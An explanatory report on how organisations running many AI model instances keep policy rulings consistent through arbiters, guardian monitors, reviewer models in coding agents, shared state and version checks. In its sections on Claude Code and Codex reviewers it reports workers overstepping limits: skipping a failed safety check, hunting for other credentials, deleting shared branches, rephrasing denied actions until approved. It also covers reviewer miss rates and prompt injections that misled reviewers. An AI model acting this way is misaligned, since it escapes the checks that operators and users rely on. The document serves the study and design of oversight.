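# Central policy arbiters and guardian monitors for AI systems that run many model instances

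## What are policy arbiters and guardian monitors, and what problem do they address?

A policy arbiter is a designated AI model, or a service built around one, that decides whether a written policy allows a particular action. The other models working under the policy must follow its decision. A guardian monitor is a separate model or program that watches what those models do and can flag or block an action without waiting for a request. Both address the same problem, which is that when an organisation runs many copies of one model at once, the copies do not all apply the rules in the same way.

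Each running copy of a model is an instance. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it can see: its instructions, the documents it has opened and the messages so far. An instance that carries out part of the task is a worker, and the policy is the set of written rules that all workers should follow. A policy question is whether the policy allows a given action in a given case, and a ruling is the answer, allow or deny, with a reason if there is one. Usually, a single organisation configures and deploys every worker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this a governed environment in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), and they warn that even there, agents that are each safe alone can fail as a group.

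### The refund desk

For example, an online shop's refund desk might have forty workers handling requests in parallel under three rules. Customers can get a refund within 14 days of purchase. After that, the shop gives refunds only "where the fault was ours". The desk can also give out up to $1,000 a day in goodwill credits to customers who are unhappy but not entitled to a refund.

A customer writes in on day 19 to return a kettle that arrived on day 16 because the courier had left it at the wrong depot. Worker 7 approves the refund because the shop chose the courier and is therefore responsible for the delay. Worker 23 gets the same request from another customer, whose kettle was in the same van, and denies it because the shop sent the parcel on time and the courier is a different company. Either reading is defensible. If the shop's owner meant to cover delays caused by couriers, worker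 23 has made a false block, denying what it should have allowed; otherwise, worker 7 has made a miss, allowing what it should have denied.

The goodwill budget can fail even when every worker reads the rule correctly. If each of the forty workers gives one customer a $30 credit, the desk spends $1,200 and exceeds its $1,000 budget, though no worker has spent more than $30. Rewording the rule would not help, because it depends on a total that no worker can see from its own context. The 14-day rule should cause little trouble, because it needs only a date and some subtraction.

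### Why identical copies disagree

The forty workers disagree partly because of how their rules are worded, even though they all have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem interpretive ambiguity. A rule such as "minimize harm" may cover only physical injury, or it may also cover harm to reputations and feelings, and a model can switch between these readings unpredictably. In the paper's example, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. It locked a couple inside for their own safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out, now reasoning that confinement did more harm than good. Courts limit the same ambiguity with appeals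 and a duty to follow earlier rulings. The paper found no counterpart to either in the methods that train models on written principles.

When wording is ambiguous enough to allow two answers, which one a model gives can depend on chance. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one, a process called sampling. If a model approves a certain request with probability *p*, two workers that see the same text will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). They disagree 50% of the time at *p* = 0.5, 37.5% at *p* = 0.25, and about 4% at *p* = 0.02. Disagreement is therefore most common in borderline cases, which the same model sometimes approves and sometimes denies.

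Such cases are easy to produce. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 310 requests as close calls under nine paraphrased real policies, including Best Buy's returns policy and the refund rules of the game store Steam. They put each request to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times, and 65 of the requests received both approvals and denials. That share is weak evidence of how often the model would contradict itself on an ordinary queue, which holds far more easy requests. Four tries also miss some inconsistency, since a request that the model approves one time in ten would still be denied all four times about two-thirds of the time.

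An operator can set the sampling temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but in practice some variation remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to the way servers group requests into batches. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order of additions changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A refund request could therefore get a different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one. Engineers can fix this by writing the calculations so that batch size does not affect the result.

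Even if the model always gave the same answer to the same text, the desk would still have a problem, because its workers do not see the same text. As *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "Shared model weights do not imply shared context." Worker 7 may have opened the courier's contract, while Worker 23 may have just dealt with three customers who lied about delivery dates.

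*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict on one rule changes when it also sees other rules. Six models judged whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They judged each rule both with that rule alone in view and with all 57. The study repeated every call five times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of random variation. Depending on the model, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, nearly always becoming more lenient when the other rules were present. In one conversation, an assistant had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when shown only the rule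 against giving regulated advice, but none when shown all 57 rules.

Inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Liao and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the whole set of rules differed from the verdict implied by its judgments on each rule separately. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. They varied the neighbouring rules but not the case history, so the result applies most directly to a desk where one worker has loaded the full manual and another only the refund page. Differences in case history probably matter too, but they did not test this.

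### Three arrangements

One remedy is an arbiter, which makes policy rulings that workers must follow. Before answering the customer, workers 7 and 23 would each stop and ask it, "Does a courier's mistake count as our fault?" But the arbiter decides only the questions that reach it, and worker 23 may never ask because it finds the rule clear. An operator can prevent this by having software send every refund for approval, whether or not the worker is in doubt. Current coding agents mostly work this way. Their software calls a reviewer, a model that approves or denies a single proposed action.

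A guardian monitor watches the refunds and credits that workers issue, whether or not a worker has doubts about a case. A monitor that can block actions holds a veto, but if it can only flag them, the decision stays with the worker and somebody reviews the case afterwards, perhaps when the money has gone. A monitor that sees all forty workers can also add up their credits, which no single worker can do. The trade term "guardian agent" dates from 2024 at the latest, when it appeared in *Top Predictions for IT Organizations and Users in 2025 and Beyond* (2024), from the market-research firm Gartner. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) defines the term to cover more than monitoring, including reviewers of AI output, monitors that track actions for follow-up, and protectors that adjust or block actions.

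The remaining arrangement has no judge over the workers. Each worker reads from a common store and decides for itself. The store may hold shared policy state, meaning the current rules, the permissions, and running totals such as the $970 in credits already spent today. It may also hold a decision log, which records past cases and their outcomes. A precedent is a past case, with its facts and ruling, that is shown to a model deciding a new one. If the log records that the desk refunded a customer last month after the courier lost a parcel, workers 7 and 23 can both use that case, but they may still disagree about whether a late parcel is like a lost one. The running total helps workers keep to the goodwill budget more than the log helps them apply the fault rule, because a number leaves less to interpret, provided that workers update it promptly and do not act on stale copies.

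An operator can combine these. A desk might keep the total in a store, send questions of fault to an arbiter and have a monitor watch everything. The workers could still agree and be wrong. If an arbiter always denies refunds for courier delays and the owner meant the opposite, its rulings are consistent, but a false block that one worker might have made is now made by all forty. This is a common error, a single mistake that reaches every worker because they all rely on the same source. Workers without an arbiter can still make common errors. Reid and colleagues describe "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, so forty copies of one model provide much less than forty independent opinions.

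### Deciding and enforcing

Network engineers worked through a similar division of labour when deciding whether an application may reserve capacity on a router, for example for a video call. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) splits the job between a decision point, which determines whether the policy allows the request, and an enforcement point, which carries out the decision. In the basic flow, the enforcement point sits on the router, receives the request and sends a query to the decision point, which is usually on a separate server. The router then admits or refuses the reservation according to the reply.

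At the refund desk, the arbiter is a decision point. The enforcement point should be whatever releases the money, such as a payment program that pays only when an approval is attached. If the worker can make the payment, the ruling is effective only if the worker complies. Zhang and colleagues built their system around this separation. A model recommends whether to permit an action, and a fixed program, the commit gate, checks the recommendation against the trusted policy before anything happens. In one of their tests, an attack leaked protected data even though the reviewing model had correctly detected it. When a fixed program deleted the data before execution, their checks found no such leaks.

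The framework of 2000 also allowed a local decision point on the router itself. The router could get a quick partial answer there, then send it with the request to the central server, which made the final decision. If the local answer was no, the router could stop, but it still had to inform the server. Yavatkar and colleagues thought that a central server suited policies common to the whole network, and that policies that depended on fast-changing local conditions might be better applied at the router. The kettle case involves both kinds of question. The meaning of "ours" is a question for the whole desk, but the worker handling the parcel is better placed to know what happened to it.

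### Outsourcing and provisioning

*COPS Usage for Policy Provisioning (COPS-PR)* (Chan, Seligson and colleagues, 2001) compares two ways of using the protocol that carried these messages, the Common Open Policy Service (COPS). Under outsourcing, the router queries the server about each reservation and waits for the answer. Under provisioning, the router connects to the server when it starts up and describes its hardware and software. The server then downloads all the policies that currently apply to the router, which makes its own decisions from then on. The server sends updates when the policies change, and the router reports changes to its own configuration.

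The arbiter is a form of outsourcing. Shared policy state is close to provisioning, although workers may fetch the rules from a store, whereas a router has them delivered. A guardian monitor doesn't match either very well. Its closest equivalent in the older design is the server's ability to send a message at any time that reverses an earlier decision. Westerinen, Schnizlein and colleagues (2001), in *Terminology for Policy-Based Management*, noted that a working system may combine outsourcing with provisioning. Outsourcing also needs a plan for when no ruling arrives. The system can block actions, which is called failing closed, or let them through, which is called failing open.

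The RFC Editor's *Moved to Historic* (2016) records that the provisioning specification is now a historical document, but the refund desk faces the same choice that the specification described. Yavatkar and colleagues wanted a policy language that mapped each request unambiguously to an action. With such a language, two routers given the same rules and the same request will do the same thing. But the refund desk's condition, "where the fault was ours", is not written in such a language. Workers given the same sentence can still interpret it in different ways, and so can a central server if it is a language model.

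### One judge or one rulebook

The phrase "central arbiter" can mean two different designs. In the first, a single instance keeps running and retains its earlier rulings, either in its context or in notes. If it has already ruled on one question about kettles, it can follow that ruling when a second question about kettles arrives. In the second design, a service starts a fresh instance for every question, gives it the rulebook and the facts, takes the ruling and discards the instance, so nothing carries over to the next question. The two designs look the same to the workers, which see one address, one name and one set of rules in either case.

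Fresh calls to a model share a rulebook but have no shared memory of how they applied it. Yao and colleagues found their borderline requests by collecting decisions from separate calls to one model, all under one policy and with no past cases in view. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, over the 2-hour limit for an automatic refund, but an update had since removed an advertised feature. The first four calls split, and in a later run of six, one call approved the refund and five denied it. A desk that sent all its questions to such a service would have a single official source of rulings but would still get conflicting rulings on a request like this one. An intermediate option is to give each fresh call the decision log to read, which preserves the record of past rulings without keeping the same judge from case to case.

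One problem specific to an arbiter with memory is that its context grows with every case, so it reads different text when ruling on the two-hundredth question than when ruling on the first. Most of the field data comes from reviewers in coding agents, which mostly apply one rulebook through many separate calls. That data is good evidence about that design, but much weaker evidence about a single arbiter that remembers its earlier decisions.

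## How does a separate reviewer rule on a worker's action?

Coding agents are programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. At first, most of them asked the developer for permission before doing anything that could cause harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who see so many of them stop reading closely. Turning the requests off would leave no check at all, so auto mode gives the job of approving actions to a second model, the reviewer. The reviewer is the decision point, and the Claude Code program is the enforcement point because it runs a command only if the reviewer permits it.

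### One command in auto mode

In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a developer asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, which can be stored on the developer's own machine or on a server that the whole team uses. The worker listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is meant to stop that command.

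Claude Code first compares each action with the user's own rules, which allow particular commands, forbid them, or require the user's approval. While auto mode is on, it ignores some of these rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", because that rule would let the worker run almost any program without review. A rule that allows one specific test command still applies.

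If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code automatically approves actions that only read, such as listing the branches, and edits to files inside the project folder. Project files are exempt from review because version control, which records successive versions of the code, lets the developer inspect the edits later. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of November 2026, edits to certain protected files go to the reviewer even when the files are in the project folder. Most other actions also go to the reviewer, including most operating system commands, requests to websites and the launch of further workers.

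In a fast first pass, the reviewer model reads the user's messages and the worker's actions, then produces a single token that means block or allow. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks, the same model gets the same text again with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is the ruling. Since only the final instruction changes, the server can reuse most of the work from the first pass.

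The command to delete the team's branches would probably fail the fast filter. In the reasoning stage, the model compares the action with the block rules, looks for an exception and then checks whether the user authorised it. "Clean up old branches" might refer only to the branches on the developer's machine, and the deletion is irreversible, so the model denies the action.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed actions when Anthropic first described this pipeline. By November 2026 the default reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers checked actions as part of the worker's own model requests, so Claude Code did not have to send separate review requests.

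A worker can also start other workers and give them parts of the task. The reviewer reads the task description before a new worker starts. This check is needed because the parent's instructions take the place of the user's message in the new worker's context, so everything the parent asked for looks as though a person had authorised it. The reviewer then applies the same rules to the new worker's actions as to the parent's. When the new worker finishes, the reviewer checks its work before the parent reads the report. If the reviewer finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

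### The rulebook

The reviewer's instructions consist of a template that is the same for every customer and three parts that an organisation can edit. The template requires the reviewer to judge a command by what it would do, whatever it looks like. If a worker writes commands into a file and then runs the file, the reviewer must judge the file's contents. The template also defines permission narrowly. Anything the worker chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as approval.

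The editable parts state the organisation's policy on which outside systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to make. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project's own code repository and has more than twenty rules that block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs and sending internal data outside the company.

Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard-deny and soft-deny rules, which makes four editable lists. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending data to outsiders. Soft-deny rules block an action unless a listed exception covers it or the user describes that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" allows a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not.

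Organisations write all four lists in ordinary sentences, so a vague rule can cause the same trouble as "where the fault was ours" does at the refund desk. Claude Code has a command that uses a model to check an organisation's custom rules for ambiguous entries. An organisation can impose entries that its developers cannot remove, but a developer can still add an exception that overrides one of its soft-deny rules. For an absolute prohibition, Anthropic recommends a fixed permission rule, which Claude Code applies before it consults the reviewer.

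The rulebook carries over from one check to the next, but the reviewer keeps no notes. If a developer tells the worker not to push code to the server, the reviewer has to find that instruction in the transcript at each check, because Claude Code does not store it as a rule. In a long session, the software may condense the transcript and drop the message, and the restriction is then lost.

### Review at the sandbox boundary

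Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs workers in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. By default, a worker can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands. It has to request approval for anything further, such as reaching a blocked website, editing a file outside the designated folder or running a command with wider permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact request, and returns a ruling with a reason. An approval lets that action run but does not loosen the sandbox's limits.

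The command to delete branches on the team's server would need the network, so the Codex worker would have to ask for approval. Codex can delete a file in the project folder without review, because that command stays inside the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the same command normally goes to the reviewer unless a rule already covers it. Codex's auto-review therefore depends heavily on where an organisation draws the sandbox boundary, and OpenAI advises customers to adjust the boundary if too many routine actions need review.

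The Codex reviewer is an agent that can make read-only checks to fill in missing facts, though it rarely does. Its default policy is public, and a business can replace the section about the business's own circumstances. Individual users can write a local policy, but the business's version takes precedence. By October 2026, Auto-review was mandatory for Codex use inside OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

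Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a feature also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe its reviewer as a small model that can open and search the project's files before it rules. Their example is the command "python script.py", which could be safe or dangerous depending on what script.py contains.

Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases through the reviewer repeatedly to find the ones on which its rulings varied. A case with six approvals and four blocks usually meant that the policy or the instructions were underspecified, so they made those more specific. If two workers each submitted such a case, they would get opposite rulings 48% of the time. Repeated testing can make one rulebook more consistent without giving the reviewer a memory, but it finds only the unstable cases that somebody thought to include. Gomes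 and McPeak do not report how many unstable cases they found or how many remained.

### The argument for separate roles

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate reviewer instead of relying on the worker to check its own actions. The worker can read the policy and usually knows more about the task than the reviewer does, but OpenAI optimises it to complete that task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Making that decision in a separate call also makes the approval policy easier to test, monitor and improve.

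Anthropic's incident log contains behaviour that fits this account. In one case, a command to deploy software failed a safety check, and the worker retried with an option that skipped the check. In another, a worker that hit a login error began searching the computer for other credentials. Both workers seem to have been trying to finish the job.

These incidents show that workers overstep, but not that a separate call judges better. Testing that would require giving one model the same policy and facts, once as the worker and once as the reviewer, and comparing its rulings. Trębacz and colleagues report no such test. The reviewer may also share some of the worker's blind spots, because the Codex reviewer is another Codex agent and auto mode uses Claude models for both roles by default.

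A separate reviewer is practical to test because a company can run it over thousands of recorded actions and count its mistakes without repeating the work that produced those actions.

### After a denial

In each of these products, the worker normally carries on after a denial. Claude Code tells it to look for a safer route and not to get around the block. In most Claude Code sessions, the only reason the worker now receives is the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". Codex passes on the reviewer's explanation and tells the worker not to pursue the same outcome by indirect means. If the worker has no materially safer alternative, it should stop and ask the user. In the branch example, it could ask which branches the developer meant.

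Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials in OpenAI's internal use. In their illustration of seven denials, four workers continued by a safer path and three stopped to ask the user. At Cursor, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and Gomes and McPeak say that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Letting workers try again makes false blocks less disruptive, since most of them require only another attempt. It also lets a worker keep rephrasing a harmful action until the reviewer approves it.

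Both Claude Code and Codex therefore limit repeated denials. Claude Code pauses auto mode after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session and goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Codex counts denials within a turn, the work it does in response to one message, and stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer denies every tenth request, Claude Code pauses at the 200th, but Codex never stops, because the last 50 reviews never include more than 5 denials.

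An unattended worker has nobody to ask. Claude Code originally ended unattended runs when they reached a limit. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the worker now keeps going, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This could matter a great deal to an organisation with many unattended workers. In one test of auto mode, the reviewer's miss rate was 17%. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one would succeed 43% of the time in three attempts and 84% of the time in ten. Successive attempts by one worker are probably similar, so the real risk should grow more slowly.

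A user can also overrule a denial. In Claude Code, the user can pick the action from a list and tell the worker to retry it, or write a message that names the action and what makes it dangerous. If a hard-deny rule forbids the action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In Codex, the user can type "/approve" and choose one recent denial to retry once. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which considers the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

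None of these overrides sets a precedent, so if another worker proposes the same action the next day, the reviewer rules on it afresh. In Codex, the approval covers only the exact action that the reviewer denied, and similar later actions need their own rulings. In Claude Code, a user who wants lasting permission can add a written exception to the rulebook. The software counts denials, but uses the count only to determine when to stop.

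### How often the rulings are right

The companies have tested their reviewers on several kinds of cases, including overeager actions and prompt injection. In an overeager action, the worker is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file to take control of the worker.

| System | Cases | Number of cases | Result |
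|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions by workers at Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% false blocks |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% misses |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% misses |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% misses |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | no figure | 99.1% approved |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | no figure | 9.7% misses |
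| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | no figure | 0.7% misses |

Auto mode's reasoning stage reduces false blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

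The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because it includes only cases where a worker attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody noticed. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and they may also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

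The comparison with paid testers comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

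The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 that the testers approved, the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

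This is good evidence that people who see many permission requests miss most of the dangerous ones. The exact gap is less certain, because the testers had none of their own code at risk and might have been more careful on their own machines. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so 89% is probably too high for subtler cases. The study did not measure false blocks, but the 0.4% figure from the earlier test makes it unlikely that auto mode did well by blocking nearly everything.

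Data from ordinary use is consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in May and June 2026 sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

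Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a further set it had not.

### Why the two companies' figures do not give a ranking

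Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and Codex Auto-review missed 9.7%, but this does not show that Auto-review is more accurate, because auto mode was tested on real incidents and Auto-review on cases OpenAI generated synthetically. The choice of cases can change the miss rate a lot. The evaluation that produced auto mode's 17% also tested it on synthetic cases of data leaks, and it missed 5.7% of those.

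The figures for harmless actions are not comparable either. Auto mode's 0.4% comes from workers' actions in general, while OpenAI measured Auto-review's 0.9% only on requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, so some of the requests Auto-review refused may have been dangerous. Both systems have also changed since these tests. Trębacz and colleagues published their results in April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review that summer.

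Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try the same 72 prompt injections on both products, ten times each, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

That result compares whole products, so it is weak evidence about the reviewers. With the safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer. Codex's safeguards cut that rate by about two-thirds, but full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

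Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Human and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes but did not expect a system of this type ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also does not protect against a worker that deliberately hides its aims, because such a worker could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic, too, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

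## How can workers share rules and rulings without a central judge?

Workers that decide policy questions for themselves can share a file of rules, live figures such as the day's budget total, and a log of past decisions. The reviewers in coding agents share a file of rules but no log of decisions, so they provide almost no evidence about how well shared logs work.

At the refund desk, a sensible arrangement might look like this:

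| Shared item | Who writes it | Who reads it | When an entry takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule file | The shop's owner | Every worker | At a time stated in the file, or when each worker next fetches it |
| Live state | The payment program, and staff who set permissions | The payment program, and workers planning a reply | As soon as the store accepts the change |
| Decision log | The payment program, or a person who approves entries | Workers, by searching for similar cases | When the search can find it |

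### Rules that change while workers are busy

When the owner changes the refund rule, each worker keeps applying the old version until it refreshes its own copy of the rule file. Suppose workers refresh every 300 seconds, and at noon the owner replaces version 7, which allows refunds within 14 days, with version 8, which allows 21. Forty workers that each make a decision every 100 seconds together make 0.4 decisions a second. If they all fetched version 7 just before noon, they will make 0.4 × 300 = 120 decisions under the old rule. If their refresh times are spread evenly, the expected number is about 60. Most of those decisions will be the same under either version, but two customers who both write in on day 18 could get different answers within the same minute.

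*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), which studies how to withdraw permissions from AI agents, compares limiting a copy's age by time with limiting it by number of operations. Under a time limit, the number of outdated actions grows with the agents' speed. If each refund worker fetched the file after every three decisions, the desk would make at most 120 decisions under the old rule, the same as with the 300-second limit. If the workers became ten times faster, the 300-second limit would allow 1,200, while the three-decision limit would still allow 120. But a worker with little to do could keep an old copy for days under the three-decision limit, so an operator would probably want both limits.

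The shop can publish a planned rule change before it takes effect. If version 8 reaches the store at 11:00 with the words "applies from noon", every worker has it by 11:05 and switches at noon. The shop should also specify in the file whether noon refers to the time of the purchase, the customer's message or the decision. Otherwise, two workers with the same version may treat a message from 11:58 differently.

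Urgent changes don't allow that much notice, so the payment program can check versions too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each approval carries the version numbers of the rules it was based on. When the action is taken, the enforcement point compares them with the current versions and rejects the approval if they don't match or it can't verify them. The worker may then ask again under the current rules.

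Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of check in FlowReview, their system for controlling what teams of agents do with shared information. They reversed the policy before the agents acted, so some prohibited actions became authorised and some authorised ones became prohibited. They tested each method on 240 cases, 120 of which called for an action that the new policy authorised.

| Method | Prohibited actions carried out, of 240 cases | Authorised actions completed, of 120 |
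|---|---|---|
| Use the old copy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the policy before proposing an action | 1 | 120 |
| Reread, then check the version and other details | 0 | 83 |

Most of the improvement came from rereading the policy. The extra check stopped one more prohibited action but also blocked 37 authorised ones. The policy changed in every case, so these numbers do not measure how often outdated rules cause errors in practice.

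In a separate test, the agents first proposed actions under the old policy. The check rejected every outdated proposal. Each agent then had one chance to correct its proposal, but none of the corrected versions passed. When the agents started again from the current policy, they completed all 120 authorised actions. A payment program that rejects an outdated refund should therefore probably have the worker make a fresh decision from the new rule file, because a corrected version of the old decision may fail again.

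### The budget race

Late in the day, the desk has given out $970 of its $1,000 in goodwill credits. Worker 7 reads the total, adds a $25 credit and gets $995, which is within the budget. Before worker 7 records its credit, worker 23 reads the same $970 and makes the same calculation. Both issue their credits, and the desk has spent $1,020. If each worker then writes back the total it calculated, the store will show $995, and a third worker may give away $5 that the desk doesn't have.

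Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization, meaning that the system acts on an approval after the facts behind it have changed. A fresher copy of the total makes the problem rarer but does not remove it, because the total can still change between reading it and spending the money.

An atomic check-and-update closes the gap. "Atomic" means that the database treats the check and the change as one step, which no other change can interrupt. In the database language SQL, the payment program could send this command for each $25 credit:

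`UPDATE budget SET spent = spent + 25 WHERE spent + 25 <= 1000`

The database runs the two workers' commands one after the other. Worker 7's command raises the total to $995. Worker 23's command would add another $25 and bring it to $1,020, so the database leaves the total unchanged and the payment program refuses the credit. Worker 23 can still offer the customer $5.

But the counter and the payment service are usually separate systems, and one can fail while the other works. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, reserves the most that an action could use before it starts, then settles the actual amount afterwards. The system releases the reservation if the action definitely never started, and charges the full amount if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. If a payment service stopped responding halfway through a $25 credit, the refund desk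 would count the $25 as spent. The desk might then deny a later customer a credit that the budget could have covered, but it would not overspend.

Reservations can also hold back work that would have fitted within the budget. *Token Budgets* (2026) compares several ways for three AI agents to share a budget. Each agent expected to need up to 31 units, but in one test all three finished and spent 69 units in total, or 23 each. With a shared budget of 60 units and no lock, all three could check the balance before any had spent anything, go ahead, and overspend by 9 units. With a lock and reservations, only one agent at a time could hold its 31 units because two reservations would total 62, even though two agents would have spent only about 46.

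The test in which all three agents finished used a simpler method. It divided a budget of 100 units in advance and gave each agent 33, so they had no shared total to race over. The refund desk could do the same by giving each of its forty workers $25 a day. But then no worker could give a $30 credit, and a busy worker would run out while others still had money.

Another option is to lock the whole system while it checks and carries out each action. Peng and Wu point out that this is safe but slow, because unrelated refunds have to wait for each other. It also works badly with human approval. If a manager takes ten minutes to approve a credit, the system must either hold up everyone else or release the lock and check the budget again afterwards. Programmers can instead write each rule into the payment code, but then they may have to change that code whenever the policy changes.

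MasuGate keeps the policy as separate text. The owner of each tool declares which shared figures the tool reads and changes, so the system can protect those figures while unrelated actions continue. In its developers' tests, a working prototype prevented stale authorizations that the comparison systems let through, including in a purchasing workflow with shared budgets and stock. The workflow followed a script and used no language model, so the result provides good evidence about the bookkeeping but none about how workers interpret rules.

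### Strong and eventual consistency

An atomic update is simplest when there is only one copy of the total. Large systems often keep several copies so that reads are fast and one broken machine doesn't stop everything. Strong consistency means that once a change is complete, every later read from any copy returns it. With eventual consistency, the copies may disagree for a while, but they will match once the changes stop and the updates have spread. The goodwill budget needs strong consistency at the moment of spending, but a list of couriers' phone numbers usually doesn't.

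Permissions often need something in between. Google's Zanzibar system stores permissions for services including Drive, Photos and YouTube, and keeps copies in more than 30 locations. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add something to it. If the system checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text.

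Zanzibar prevents this by attaching a time to the new text:

1. Alice removes Bob, and Zanzibar records the change at time T0.
2. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions, says yes and returns a token containing a later time, T1. The service stores the token with the text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the token with its question. Zanzibar must answer from permissions at least as recent as T1, which include the removal at T0, so it says no.

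The timestamps have to put changes in the right order, even when different machines record them. Zanzibar relies on Spanner, Google's global database, which assigns a later timestamp to any change that follows from an earlier one.

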